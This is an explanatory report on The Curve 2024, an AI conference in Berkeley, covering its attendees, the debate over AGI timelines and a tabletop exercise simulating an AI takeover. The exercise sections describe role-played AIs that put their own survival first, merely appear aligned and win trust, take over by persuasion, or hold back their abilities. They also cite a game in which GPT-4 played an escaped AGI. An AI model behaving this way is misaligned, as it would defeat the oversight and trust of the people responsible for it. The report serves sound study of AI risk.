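# The Curve 2024: a conference of AI safety advocates, sceptics and accelerationists in Berkeley

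## The conference, its organisers and who attended

The Curve, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence, took place from 22 to 24 November 2024 at Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, California. Its organisers wanted people who fear advanced AI to spend a weekend with people who doubt its power or who want companies to build it faster. About 220 people came, most of them by invitation. The organisers had planned for 150, according to *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, The Curve's page for prospective sponsors. The dates and headcount come from the *November 2024 newsletter* (2024) of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, attended the conference.

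### Terms, camps and the moment

Much of the talk that weekend concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, neither of which yet existed. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the mental work a person can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. People in the field call their estimates of when such milestones will arrive "timelines", and the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff". Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. A faster takeoff leaves less time to find and repair a failure of alignment, so people who disagree about its speed soon disagree about how dangerous it would be.

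People in the AI safety camp put preventing catastrophe from advanced AI first. Critics call them "doomers". Accelerationists, who often use the label "e/acc", want faster AI development and little government regulation. The two camps mostly agree that AI will be enormously powerful but disagree about how to respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, reject that premise. They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, a view they later named "AI as normal technology". A conference can therefore be unbalanced by lacking either people who want faster development or people who doubt that AI will have such dramatic effects.

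The timing made the disagreements somewhat sharper. Donald Trump had won the US presidential election seventeen days before the conference began. Less than two months before the conference, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large AI models that had divided those invited. People also disagreed about whether AI progress had stalled. For years companies had improved their models by "scaling", making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Critics now argued that the returns were diminishing and that the limits were permanent. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who attended, described and rejected this argument two weeks later in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*.

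Newton also listed the questions the conference set out to discuss: whether AI threatens human existence, whether its development should slow down or speed up, whether and when governments should regulate it, whether it is a matter of national security, and when to expect AGI. His list also included "open weights". Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A company that publishes its weights lets anyone build on its work, but it cannot take them back if someone uses them to cause harm.

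### Who ran it and who paid

Rachel Weinberg founded and ran the 2024 conference. Steve Newman, a co-founder of the startup that became Google Docs, says so most directly in Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. Weinberg was then a co-founder of Manifund, a platform through which donors fund charitable projects, and is listed as such on the 2024 team page of Manifest, a forecasting festival held at Lighthaven that June. Before the event, the blogger Scott Alexander credited The Curve to "the Manifold/Manifest/Manifund team" in a short notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 352*. Manifold is a prediction market, a site where users bet on future events. Austin Chen co-founded both Manifold and Manifund.

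So Manifund's people were behind the event, but Alexander's phrase is too loose to show whether Manifund itself was the formal host in 2024. Second Thoughts' *The Curve 2025* (2025), the announcement of the second edition, lists Manifund as a co-host for 2025.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI did not yet exist when the first conference took place, although later publicity can leave the impression that it was the organiser. Newman, Weinberg and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman founded the institute, a think tank that holds meetings of experts and publishes analysis, in 2025, the year given in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Golden Gate Institute for AI* (2025). Newman wrote that the first Curve predated the institute, and the 2025 announcement describes the institute as "partly inspired by" that event. Weinberg brought the conference with her to the institute.

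The conference's funding is harder to trace. According to Astral Codex Ten, tickets cost $100 for students and between $300 and $800 for everyone else. Ticket sales would have raised $176,000 if all 220 attendees had paid the top price, but the true sum was surely lower. The organisers also offered sponsorship packages for $10,000 each and were open to negotiating other arrangements. It is unclear who bought one, if anyone did. A $450,000 Packard Foundation grant sometimes mentioned in connection with The Curve cannot have paid for the conference, because it was core support for the institute, which began later.

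### The venue and the programme

Lighthaven is a former hotel that a group of rationalists turned into an event space, as Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* explained in *Is Intel Cooked?* (2024), an episode of Hard Fork, the podcast he presented with Newton. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of a community that grew up around blogs on reasoning and the risks of AI, and many belong to the safety camp. The writer Eli Pariser, who went a year later, described the venue in Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve* as a quirky cluster of houses, with many sessions in rooms the size of a living room.

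The organisers invited most of the guests, though Alexander's notice also included a link for applications. On the sponsorship page, the organisers promised engineers and researchers from the leading AI companies, along with policy analysts, bloggers, academics, investors and grantmakers. They also promised "safety, slow down, open source, and progress advocates alike".

The conference included staged debates, one about who should be liable for harm from AI models and another about timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for some two decades, answered questions for an hour in a session called "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Some attendees spent about three hours on a tabletop exercise, a role-play in which players act for governments, companies or AIs as a scenario unfolds. The programme also had a panel on journalism and a screening of a forthcoming documentary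 about SB 1047, and people could pin their forecasts to a large poster on one wall. Newman wrote that topics ran from applications of AI to "zero-days", software flaws that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix.

### Who was there

The people listed below attended the 2024 conference, according to a dated account or a testimonial from before the second edition. Affiliations are as of 2024, and the grouping is approximate because several of these people would resist a label.

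| Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety camp | Eliezer Yudkowsky; Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI | Hard Fork |
| AI companies | Jack Clark of Anthropic | Second Thoughts |
| AI companies | Other staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Foresight Institute |
| Wary of regulation | Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre | Second Thoughts |
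| Doubters of rapid change | One of the two authors of *AI Snake Oil* | Hard Fork |
| Policy and technology groups | Dave Kasten, a consultant on AI policy; Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation | Second Thoughts |
| Policy and technology groups | Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation | Second Thoughts |
| Policy and technology groups | Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute | Foresight Institute |
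| Press and podcasts | Kevin Roose and Casey Newton | Hard Fork |
| Press and podcasts | Nathan Labenz of the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* | Second Thoughts |

Roose did not say which *AI Snake Oil* author he saw, but it was probably Kapoor. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* page, which lists fifty names from the first two conferences, includes Kapoor but not Narayanan. The page doesn't give years, so it is weak evidence of who attended in 2024 without a second source. Eleven of the fifty, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the novelist Ted Chiang, are also on the public attendee list quoted in *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), so attendance in 2025 would be enough to explain why they are on the page. The page also lists Gary Marcus, a psychologist and the best-known critic of the claim that scaling will lead to AGI, but not the year he came. His attendance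 in 2024 would bear on how well the organisers had covered the sceptical side. Alexander had written only that he hoped to attend.

### The complaint of one-sidedness

Newton thought the organisers had fallen short if they had wanted thoughtful debate between accelerationists and people who favour slowing down. He wrote in Platformer that the weekend was "long on existential dread" and that he did not think he had heard anyone say development should speed up. On Hard Fork he called it a minor flaw that the organisers had mostly found people who expected superintelligence very soon and were very nervous about it. Roose broadly agreed. He saw several clusters of attendees, with the safety camp the biggest "by far", and said the view of AI as a normal technology was represented but was a minority position.

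Newton and Roose work together and had compared notes, so their accounts are not fully independent. Neither could have heard more than a fraction of what 220 people said to one another over two and a half days. But Newton is probably right about the size of the safety majority, because he shares its worries and had no motive to complain that it was too prominent. He argues in his essay that AI is "real and dangerous", and he found the conference highly useful.

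People with other views did come, including Ball, an opponent of SB 1047, who took part in the debate on liability, and the economist Eli Dourado, who was there to talk about growth. Some attendees had hoped for loud arguments with accelerationists, but the disagreements that surfaced were friendly and fairly moderate. This may be partly because of who accepts an invitation to a weekend at a rationalist venue. The organisers' wish for guests "working to shape the trajectory of transformative AI" must also have had an effect. That description left room for accelerationists but rather little for sceptics, since someone who thinks AI is overhyped is unlikely to spend a career shaping its trajectory.

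Other attendees were much more positive about the mix. Gastfriend wrote that people from different "tribes" had made the event far more interesting than the usual conference, where people reinforce each other's ideas. Kasten felt he now understood in much more detail how a range of people, including Clark, Kokotajlo and Ball, saw things from the inside. Labenz said the weekend "did not feel like an awkward Thanksgiving" and called it a meeting of minds in good faith. Misha Glouberman praised the care that had gone into the event's design rather than the mix of attendees.

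All four of these remarks reached the public through the organisers, who printed them in the announcement seeking applicants for 2025 and also included Kasten's and Gastfriend's in the essay that launched the institute. The organisers were promoting their work, so they were unlikely to include criticism. The announcement opens with Roose's line that the conference felt like "an event where history was happening", for example, but omits his observation about the dominance of the safety camp.

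Still, selection does not make the praise false, and most of it is compatible with what Newton reported. Gastfriend was comparing The Curve with other conferences, and it could be more mixed than those while still having one camp in a clear majority, which seems to be what happened. Labenz's remark about Thanksgiving may even describe the same thing Newton found lacking, since an argument between people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up would have been much more like an awkward family dinner.

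### The later editions

The guest list broadened after 2024. About 350 people attended the 2025 edition, which the institute and Manifund hosted together on 3–5 October, again at Lighthaven. Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) collects responses from attendees including the president of the American Federation of Teachers, the head of a civil liberties group, a policy director at Meta and Joe Allen, an editor at the populist-right programme *War Room*. The organisers chose these responses too, but they do show that such people came. The institute was the sole host of the 2026 edition, on 2–4 October. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* promised "Accelerationists and safety advocates" and advertised the president of the Service Employees International Union and two members of Congress as speakers. Most of the added breadth came from labour, government and civil society,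 which are unlikely places to find people who want AI to move faster. The people most likely to fill the gap Newton had noticed were Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI whom the institute also listed. Newton and Roose were on the programme as well.

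## Forecasts and the debate on when AGI will arrive

Attendees at the 2024 conference could stick pins in a wall poster to show when they expected several milestones to be reached. Each milestone had a timeline running from the present to 2280. Roose described four of them on Hard Fork on 6 December 2024. The first was AI that can do 95% of current remote work more cheaply than people. The others were a year in which AI pushes US economic growth above 10%, medicine that lets people live past 150, and a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical swarm of solar collectors surrounding the sun to capture its energy. Roose was surprised by how many people had put the Dyson sphere in the 2030s or 2040s.

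Hardly anyone thinks people could build such a thing unaided in the next twenty years. Whoever predicted it for the 2030s must have expected superintelligence well before then, followed by unprecedented industrial expansion.

The pins are weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed. The organisers had chosen most of the attendees, and people could see earlier pins before placing their own, which tends to pull estimates together. Anyone who thought a milestone would never arrive had no way to show that on the line. Some milestones were also vague. Nobody now alive could turn 150 before the late 2050s, so an earlier pin for that milestone was a guess about medicine that no one could have checked on the date given. Nobody seems to have published a count, so it is unclear whether Roose saw a few early pins or many. His account does show that people at the conference could publicly predict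 a Dyson sphere in the 2030s without much embarrassment.

Forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question disagreed widely. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three of them estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs, which is close to the poster's first milestone. Each gave a median, the time within which they thought this was as likely as not to happen. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40.

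### The debate in November 2024

Kokotajlo debated a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, probably Kapoor, that weekend. No recording seems to be public, so the only account left is a few sentences from Roose and Newton.

Roose heard the sceptic argue that AI is a normal technology and won't have outsized effects, at least on the timescales many people there had in mind. But to Newton, it felt like a debate between superintelligence in 2026 and in 2028. Roose replied that even the sceptics in this world expected AI to change everything within "a decade or two at most".

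Newton's dates fit neither side's published views. Eleven days before the conference opened, Kokotajlo and Narayanan appeared on Undark's podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, while Narayanan said that people who thought AGI was near had been wrong for 70 years. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an article they wrote with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues. It is hard to see how anyone with that view could have argued for superintelligence in 2028.

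Newton may have been exaggerating for effect. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to get top marks on most existing tests of ability within a few years, and a listener could easily mistake that for a forecast of superintelligence. Pariser noticed the opposite mistake at the 2025 edition, writing in Second Thoughts that people often think the sceptics expect slower progress than they do.

The date of AGI's arrival determines how much time there is to prepare. Kokotajlo told Undark that if AGI were 15 years away, it would be too early to regulate it. He also guessed that, at the current pace, researchers would need about ten more years to understand what goes on inside trained models. By that estimate, companies will build AGI before they understand it if it is three years away, but may have time to spare if it is thirty years away.

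### How AI research could speed itself up

In April 2025 Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others. He had already outlined its main argument to Undark. First, AI learns to code well enough to do the work of a research engineer. It still lacks what researchers call taste, so it runs experiments that teach little or misreads their results. Companies then train it until it can handle the whole research process. Research inside these companies becomes at least ten times faster and soon produces AI that is better than people at everything else too. Kokotajlo thought the step from automated research engineer to superintelligence would probably take less than a year.

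In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder, working at 30 times human speed, in March 2027. By the time AI is slightly better than the best human researchers, AI research runs 25 times faster. Kokotajlo explained where that number came from on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), a podcast debate with Narayanan.

An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person gets through a month's thinking in a day, but its computers don't run any faster. For each unit of thinking, it therefore has a thirtieth of the computing power for experiments. Kokotajlo's team asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. If *s* is the factor by which a thirtieth of the computing power would slow them down, then

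speed-up = 30 / *s*

If *s* were 6, research would go five times faster. For this formula alone to give 25, *s* would have to be 1.2, which would mean that researchers hardly missed the other twenty-nine thirtieths. So a good part of the estimate seems to rest on something else, probably the team's second method, which was to look for possible efficiency gains throughout the research process and add them up. Kokotajlo called the calculation hasty, though he said the team had lowered the result to be cautious. The argument would still hold with a much smaller number, but the forecast dates would be later.

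In *AI 2027*, the economy looks much the same in 2027 as in 2025, because most of the change happens inside the AI companies. The wider transformation starts in 2028. Kokotajlo accepts that factories, regulations and cautious customers will slow it down, but he expects superintelligent AI to overcome these obstacles in about a year, while Narayanan expects this to take decades.

He gave two reasons. First, in many fields the best people work several times faster than ordinary professionals. He argued that when a few people are that far ahead, the fastest person so far is unlikely to have reached the limit of what is possible, so AI might be another three to five times faster. Second, he argued that the United States and China will each fear losing to the other, so their governments will sweep regulations aside, much as the US government turned car factories over to building aircraft in the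 Second World War.

The first reason is more convincing for design than for construction. A very good engineer can save months of wasted effort, but concrete still has to set and machine tools still have to arrive. Kokotajlo's team also seems less sure of the economic side than the scenario suggests. At the 2025 conference, according to Second Thoughts, they were not confident that AI would contribute even 1% of GDP by 2028.

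### Why the sceptics expect it to take decades

Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that shares its name with their April 2025 essay. On Bankless, Narayanan divided the path from a new technology to its effects into four steps. Researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into products, and users learn to fit those products into their work. Finally, business models, laws and norms adapt, which takes longest. He argued that ChatGPT had changed people's work much more slowly than many had predicted. Kokotajlo answered that the change had been about as fast as he himself had predicted. His reply was fair, because his own forecast includes slow adoption of today's AI.

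Narayanan also disputes the idea of superintelligence. Computers beat people at chess because chess depends on calculation, and people can only calculate so much. He thinks most tasks are more like writing. People disagree about what good writing is, and some of the knowledge that would improve it can come only from dealing with the world or experimenting on people. There is also a limit to how persuasive any text can be. In his view, running a million copies of an AI at 50 times human speed would do little to overcome these limits.

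Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence, as he defines it, only has to be better than the best humans at every important mental task, and that the margin could be small in fields where humans are already close to the limit. When Narayanan asked why an AI only slightly better than people should cause a dramatic acceleration, Kokotajlo cited its speed.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagree largely about how far faster thinking can make up for a lack of experience. Kokotajlo's case is strongest for AI research, where most experiments run on computers and an AI can start the next one as soon as the last one finishes. Narayanan's is much stronger for medicine or law, where an experiment may take years and needs other people's consent.

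The point about persuasion had also come up at the 2024 conference. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #92: Behind the Curve* (2024), described a frustrating conversation with people who thought humans were already close to the limit of persuasiveness. He found this absurd, arguing that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then take unlimited time to think and rehearse the conversation with simulated people. He admitted that he had failed to persuade them.

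Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, as the blogger dkalish explained in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* after watching Kapoor debate Lifland in May 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an AI has power only if people and institutions give it some, so they would focus mostly on rules about who may use AI, for what and under whose supervision. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will inevitably become more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Kapoor expects many people's jobs to become monitoring and checking AI, but Lifland thinks that will last only until AI is better at the checking too.

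The weak point in this argument is competition. A company or an army that keeps a human check on every decision may lose to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hand over power it would prefer to keep. dkalish thought Kapoor and Narayanan had paid too little attention to rivalry with China, which is central to *AI 2027*.

Narayanan has named something that would change his mind. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked him to imagine that a small team had built an AI agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents that reliable.

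### What the two sides agree on

The 2025 article in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop held that July by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. The participants, including Kapoor and Larsen, looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a list of points in common, drawing partly on conversations at The Curve, though he did not say at which edition.

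Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", the article's term for AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan can easily concede the second point because they don't expect strong AGI that soon. But they say that if it did arrive by then, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

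Both sides also thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, by 2027 or 2028. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of 2029, and none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of that year. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between the two but think it is smaller.

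On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They wanted independent auditors to examine the most advanced AI, and they thought it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret. These points are probably more useful to a government than the shared forecasts, because they hold whichever side is right about when AGI will arrive.

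The authors of *AI 2027* also gave their medians for strong AGI, which had moved later since they published the scenario.

| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Even in April, all three thought strong AGI was more likely to come after 2027 than in 2027. They attributed the later dates to events since April and improvements to their forecasting model.

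In June 2026 Hard Fork (2026) released a conversation with Kapoor and Kokotajlo, held in front of a live audience in San Francisco. They still disagreed on the main point. Kapoor expected AI to spread gradually, while Kokotajlo thought an unprecedented acceleration was "just around the corner".

### Checking the forecasts

None of the poster's four milestones had arrived by December 2026, which rules out only the very earliest pins. The two sides also shared some much shorter-term expectations. At the 2025 edition, Kapoor and *AI 2027*'s lead author agreed that the size of the coding tasks AI can do alone might quadruple within a year, according to Second Thoughts. METR, a group that tests AI, uses a very similar measure, based on how long skilled humans need for tasks that AI completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put this length at about an hour and found that it had been doubling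 about every seven months. Quadrupling within a year means doubling every six months, so Kapoor accepted that progress might be slightly faster than METR had measured.

The first step of Kokotajlo's argument, in which AI takes over the coding inside AI companies, was under way by October 2025. Pariser reported in Second Thoughts that a senior official at the conference said AI was writing 90% of the code at one of the leading companies. Another attendee cautioned against reading too much into this, because the companies know better than anyone how to adapt their models to their own work and so may underestimate how hard it will be to use AI as widely elsewhere. This objection is close to Narayanan's point about slow adoption.

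The second step, in which AI learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as a good researcher, is harder to judge from outside. Pariser got the impression that people at the 2025 conference thought AI that could build better AI was still some time away, though possibly only a few years.

Economic figures are less help in choosing between the two sides. According to Second Thoughts, Kapoor and Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, both expected AI revenue to keep growing exponentially in 2026, perhaps to $60–70 billion a year, so rapid growth in the industry would fit either view. The US economy as a whole has not come near 10% growth. It last grew that fast during the Second World War, the period Kokotajlo takes as his model for 2028. Since he and Narayanan both expected the economy to look much the same until at least 2027, its ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against either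 of them.

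## The role-played superintelligence crisis

Attendees could also act out a version of Kokotajlo's forecast in his tabletop exercise. Two groups played it at the 2024 conference. Mowshowitz played in the outdoor group and wrote about the game the following week. Roose watched most of a game.

### How the exercise works

Each player gets a role. Roose listed several on Hard Fork: the US government, the Chinese government, OpenAI, Elon Musk, and a combined role for the press and the public. Someone also played Russia. Mowshowitz's group had one player for NATO and other US allies, and another for all the AIs.

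The game moves through dated checkpoints. At each one, the players work out what AI can do and then react in character. They can make deals, spy on each other, lobby the president or try to take over a company. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a later run in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. A facilitator from Kokotajlo's team guided that game, and AI improved at the pace the team had forecast.

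The game uses dice to settle contests between characters. A roll also decides what the AIs want, because the designers regard alignment as unsolved. Adler, who played the AI, rolled badly. His character wasn't evil, but it was to put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

### The game Mowshowitz played

Mowshowitz played OpenAI, which in practice meant playing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he tried to do what he thought Altman would do. He took the alignment team's warnings seriously and gave it roughly what it insisted on, but he went no further because he didn't think Altman would have. At one point the company tried to warn the president about alignment, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

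The United States then combined its leading AI projects into one. Altman fought for control of the new project and lost on a die roll, and Mowshowitz was suddenly playing Musk instead. The player for NATO and the allies kept joking that those countries had made themselves irrelevant.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, played the AIs. The human players relied on them more and more. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to work by then, and that misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

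The game nevertheless ended well, because the first roll for the AIs' values was "true morality". Mowshowitz compared this to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. If the roll had made the AIs misaligned, which Mowshowitz considers far more likely in reality, he believed the game would have ended badly one way or another. The lucky roll contributed more to the good ending than anything the humans did, although they could still have ruined it.

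### Which game Roose watched

Roose described players representing Russia and China trying to steal the weights of leading American models. In the role-play, he also saw Musk persuade Trump to nationalise OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and put him in charge of all three.

Roose and Mowshowitz probably describe the same game, though neither account confirms it. In both accounts, Musk ended up running a combined American project. The main difficulty is that Roose remembered one player as OpenAI and another as Musk, whereas Mowshowitz played first Altman and then Musk. Someone else could have played Musk at the start, with Mowshowitz taking over the role once Musk led the merged project. In the other game, a player Mowshowitz calls Anton, who disagreed with most people at such conferences much more strongly than Mowshowitz did, played the AIs. If Roose saw that game instead, Musk took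 over American AI in both games.

They also give different dates. Mowshowitz called the exercise a takeoff scenario set in 2026, while Roose placed the checkpoints in 2027. One of them may have misremembered, but both could be right. At the pace of Adler's game, the three hours Roose mentioned would allow six rounds, which would cover about a year and a half of the scenario if each round stood for three months. If the game began in the second half of 2026, most of its rounds would then have been set in 2027.

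### Why the players trusted the AIs

The most important of the three lessons Mowshowitz drew from the game was how strongly the situation pushed everyone towards trusting the AIs, even though everyone would be lost if the AIs were misaligned. Responding to Kulveit's summary of the game, he wrote that the AIs only had to appear helpful and aligned, and didn't need to manipulate anyone.

Two rival powers might each have an AI that seems trustworthy, with no way to check whether it is. Keeping people in charge would slow a power down. If only one power did this, it would lose the race to a rival whose AI was aligned, and would suffer the catastrophe anyway if the rival's AI was misaligned. It would therefore give up a lot for hardly any extra safety. Both would be safer if they both kept people in charge, but each would need confidence that the other was doing so.

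This reasoning assumes that handing decisions to AI brings a large advantage and that one side's misaligned AI would be a disaster for both. If human checking slowed a country down only slightly, or if a misaligned AI mostly damaged the country that used it, waiting would often be the better choice. Kapoor and Narayanan would reject the first assumption, at least for the coming decades. The exercise can't settle that disagreement because its rules already make faster AI decisive.

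His second lesson was about priorities. Let *a* be the chance that ordinary alignment work produces AIs with good values, *k* the chance that people then avoid spoiling the result, and *r* the chance that they rescue the situation if the AIs come out badly. Then

chance of a good outcome = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

A small improvement in *k* matters in proportion to *a*, and a small improvement in *r* matters in proportion to 1 − *a*. People who think alignment will probably fail tend to concentrate on *r*, trying to repair the AIs or stop the race. Mowshowitz concluded that avoiding unforced losses may deserve as much attention, depending on how likely a good start is. A war between nuclear powers would be an unforced loss even if every AI were aligned.

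The third lesson was that the order in which AI gains its abilities matters a lot. Mowshowitz singled out superhuman persuasion, because an AI that gains it early can influence presidents and chief executives while they are still deciding how far to trust it and may not yet have set limits. In a later run, AIs that were very persuasive, but not yet superhumanly so, effectively took over by persuasion. That result is only as believable as the assumption that AI will be so persuasive, which people at the 2024 conference had disputed.

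### What role-play can reveal

Role-play is good at exposing plans that depend on other people behaving conveniently. A policy paper can recommend that companies take alignment concerns to the president, but when OpenAI tried this in the game, it found the president distracted. This suggests that the company should have another plan, though it doesn't show how likely a real president is to ignore the warning.

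Players also find moves that designers may not have considered. In one run, misaligned AIs largely refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, an aligned AI kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities. This horrified the other players, who took it as a sign of misalignment, but the AI's player said afterwards that the AI had been trying to make the transition smoother. A single run can show that a possibility deserves thought, but it is almost no evidence of how probable that possibility is.

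Kristan Wheaton, a professor at the US Army War College, wrote in the college's online journal War Room (2020) that wargames are very good at implicitly teaching people a mental model of a problem. This is a good reason to use them in training, but it should make people cautious about treating them as evidence. Players learn the designer's model whether or not it is right, and three hours of playing through its consequences can make it seem much more certain than it is.

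Most games of Kokotajlo's exercise end with the development of superintelligence, according to *About Us*, a page from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he runs. This frequency isn't evidence for his forecast, because the rules have AI improving at the speed he forecasts unless someone stops it. The share of games that end well isn't evidence of how likely alignment is either, because over many games it would largely reflect the odds that the designers set for the dice.

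The outcome also depends on who plays. Mowshowitz played Altman according to his own idea of him, and most people at the conference already worried about losing control of AI. Mowshowitz wanted to see people with national security experience play. He had heard that a somewhat similar group once did and that their game was "rather hopeful in key ways". A secondhand account of one game is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the Curve players' choices were inevitable.

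Roose was struck that well-informed players found Musk's takeover plausible. Their reaction is evidence of what insiders could imagine in November 2024, when Musk was one of President-elect Trump's closest allies. Newton agreed that the plot was plausible if the alliance lasted, but Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025.

It is also hard for people to play something cleverer than themselves. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A human player may therefore make the AIs too weak, while a generous facilitator may make them too strong by letting doubtful plans succeed. In *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game*, Griffin and Riggs (2024) reported a game in which six people played against an escaped AGI without knowing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was choosing its moves. In a matrix game, players propose actions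 and argue over whether they would work, and an umpire rolls dice weighted by the arguments. GPT-4 played competently, and no human had to imitate the AGI, but GPT-4 was not a superintelligence either.

### Comparison with other exercises

Intelligence Rising, an older game about the race to build advanced AI, offers a partial check. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the game. Teams in the game typically represent governments and technology companies.

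The designers found that companies usually end up racing, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally, as Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that think they are losing sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader. These findings fit what Mowshowitz saw and come from a different team's game with different rules, which is some evidence that the pull towards racing isn't peculiar to Kokotajlo's design. But both games cast players as rivals in a race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues also drew their findings from facilitators' experience of running the game, which can reveal recurring patterns but can't isolate their causes.

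Changing one assumption and playing again is more informative. Kokotajlo's team has done something close to this. In one variant, the US government is unusually competent and afraid of losing control of AI, and it leads an international pause. When one group played it, the humans won easily. In a second variant, China has that competence and fear instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer ways to put pressure on other countries, so it had little to offer an American government that refused to stop. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Two games can't establish that a pause needs American leadership, but China's weak bargaining position is one reason it might.

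RAND, a research organisation that has long used wargames, has narrowed the question further. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants acted as a committee of the National Security Council, the body that advises the US president on security, and had to recommend a response. Each exercise in the RAND series gives participants an acute crisis. Researchers learn less this way about how AI might develop, but using the same crisis in every run makes it easier to tell which recommendations result from the situation and which from the participants.

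### From the exercise to *AI 2027*

The Curve games took place while Kokotajlo and his colleagues were working on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. According to its introduction, *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, trends, earlier forecasts and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called predicting superhuman AI an impossible task, but thought that working through a whole scenario made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They compared this to the US military's games about a war over Taiwan.

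The games helped to shape the scenario and the scenario now sets up the games, so agreement between them is not independent support for either. The version of the exercise that AI Futures Project described after publication starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen its weights, whereas players at The Curve were still trying to steal weights. The designers chose April 2027 because they regard it as the last moment in the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction.

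Kulveit came away unconvinced that the scenario would be accurate. After its publication, he bet that it would prove less accurate by April 2028 than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. According to AI Futures Project, Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong. He should expect to make money only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than eight in nine. Mowshowitz is one of the possible judges.

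AI Futures Project had run the exercise more than 30 times by the time it described the published version. The game now lasts four hours and takes 8 to 14 people. Past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cyberattacks have occurred in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few.

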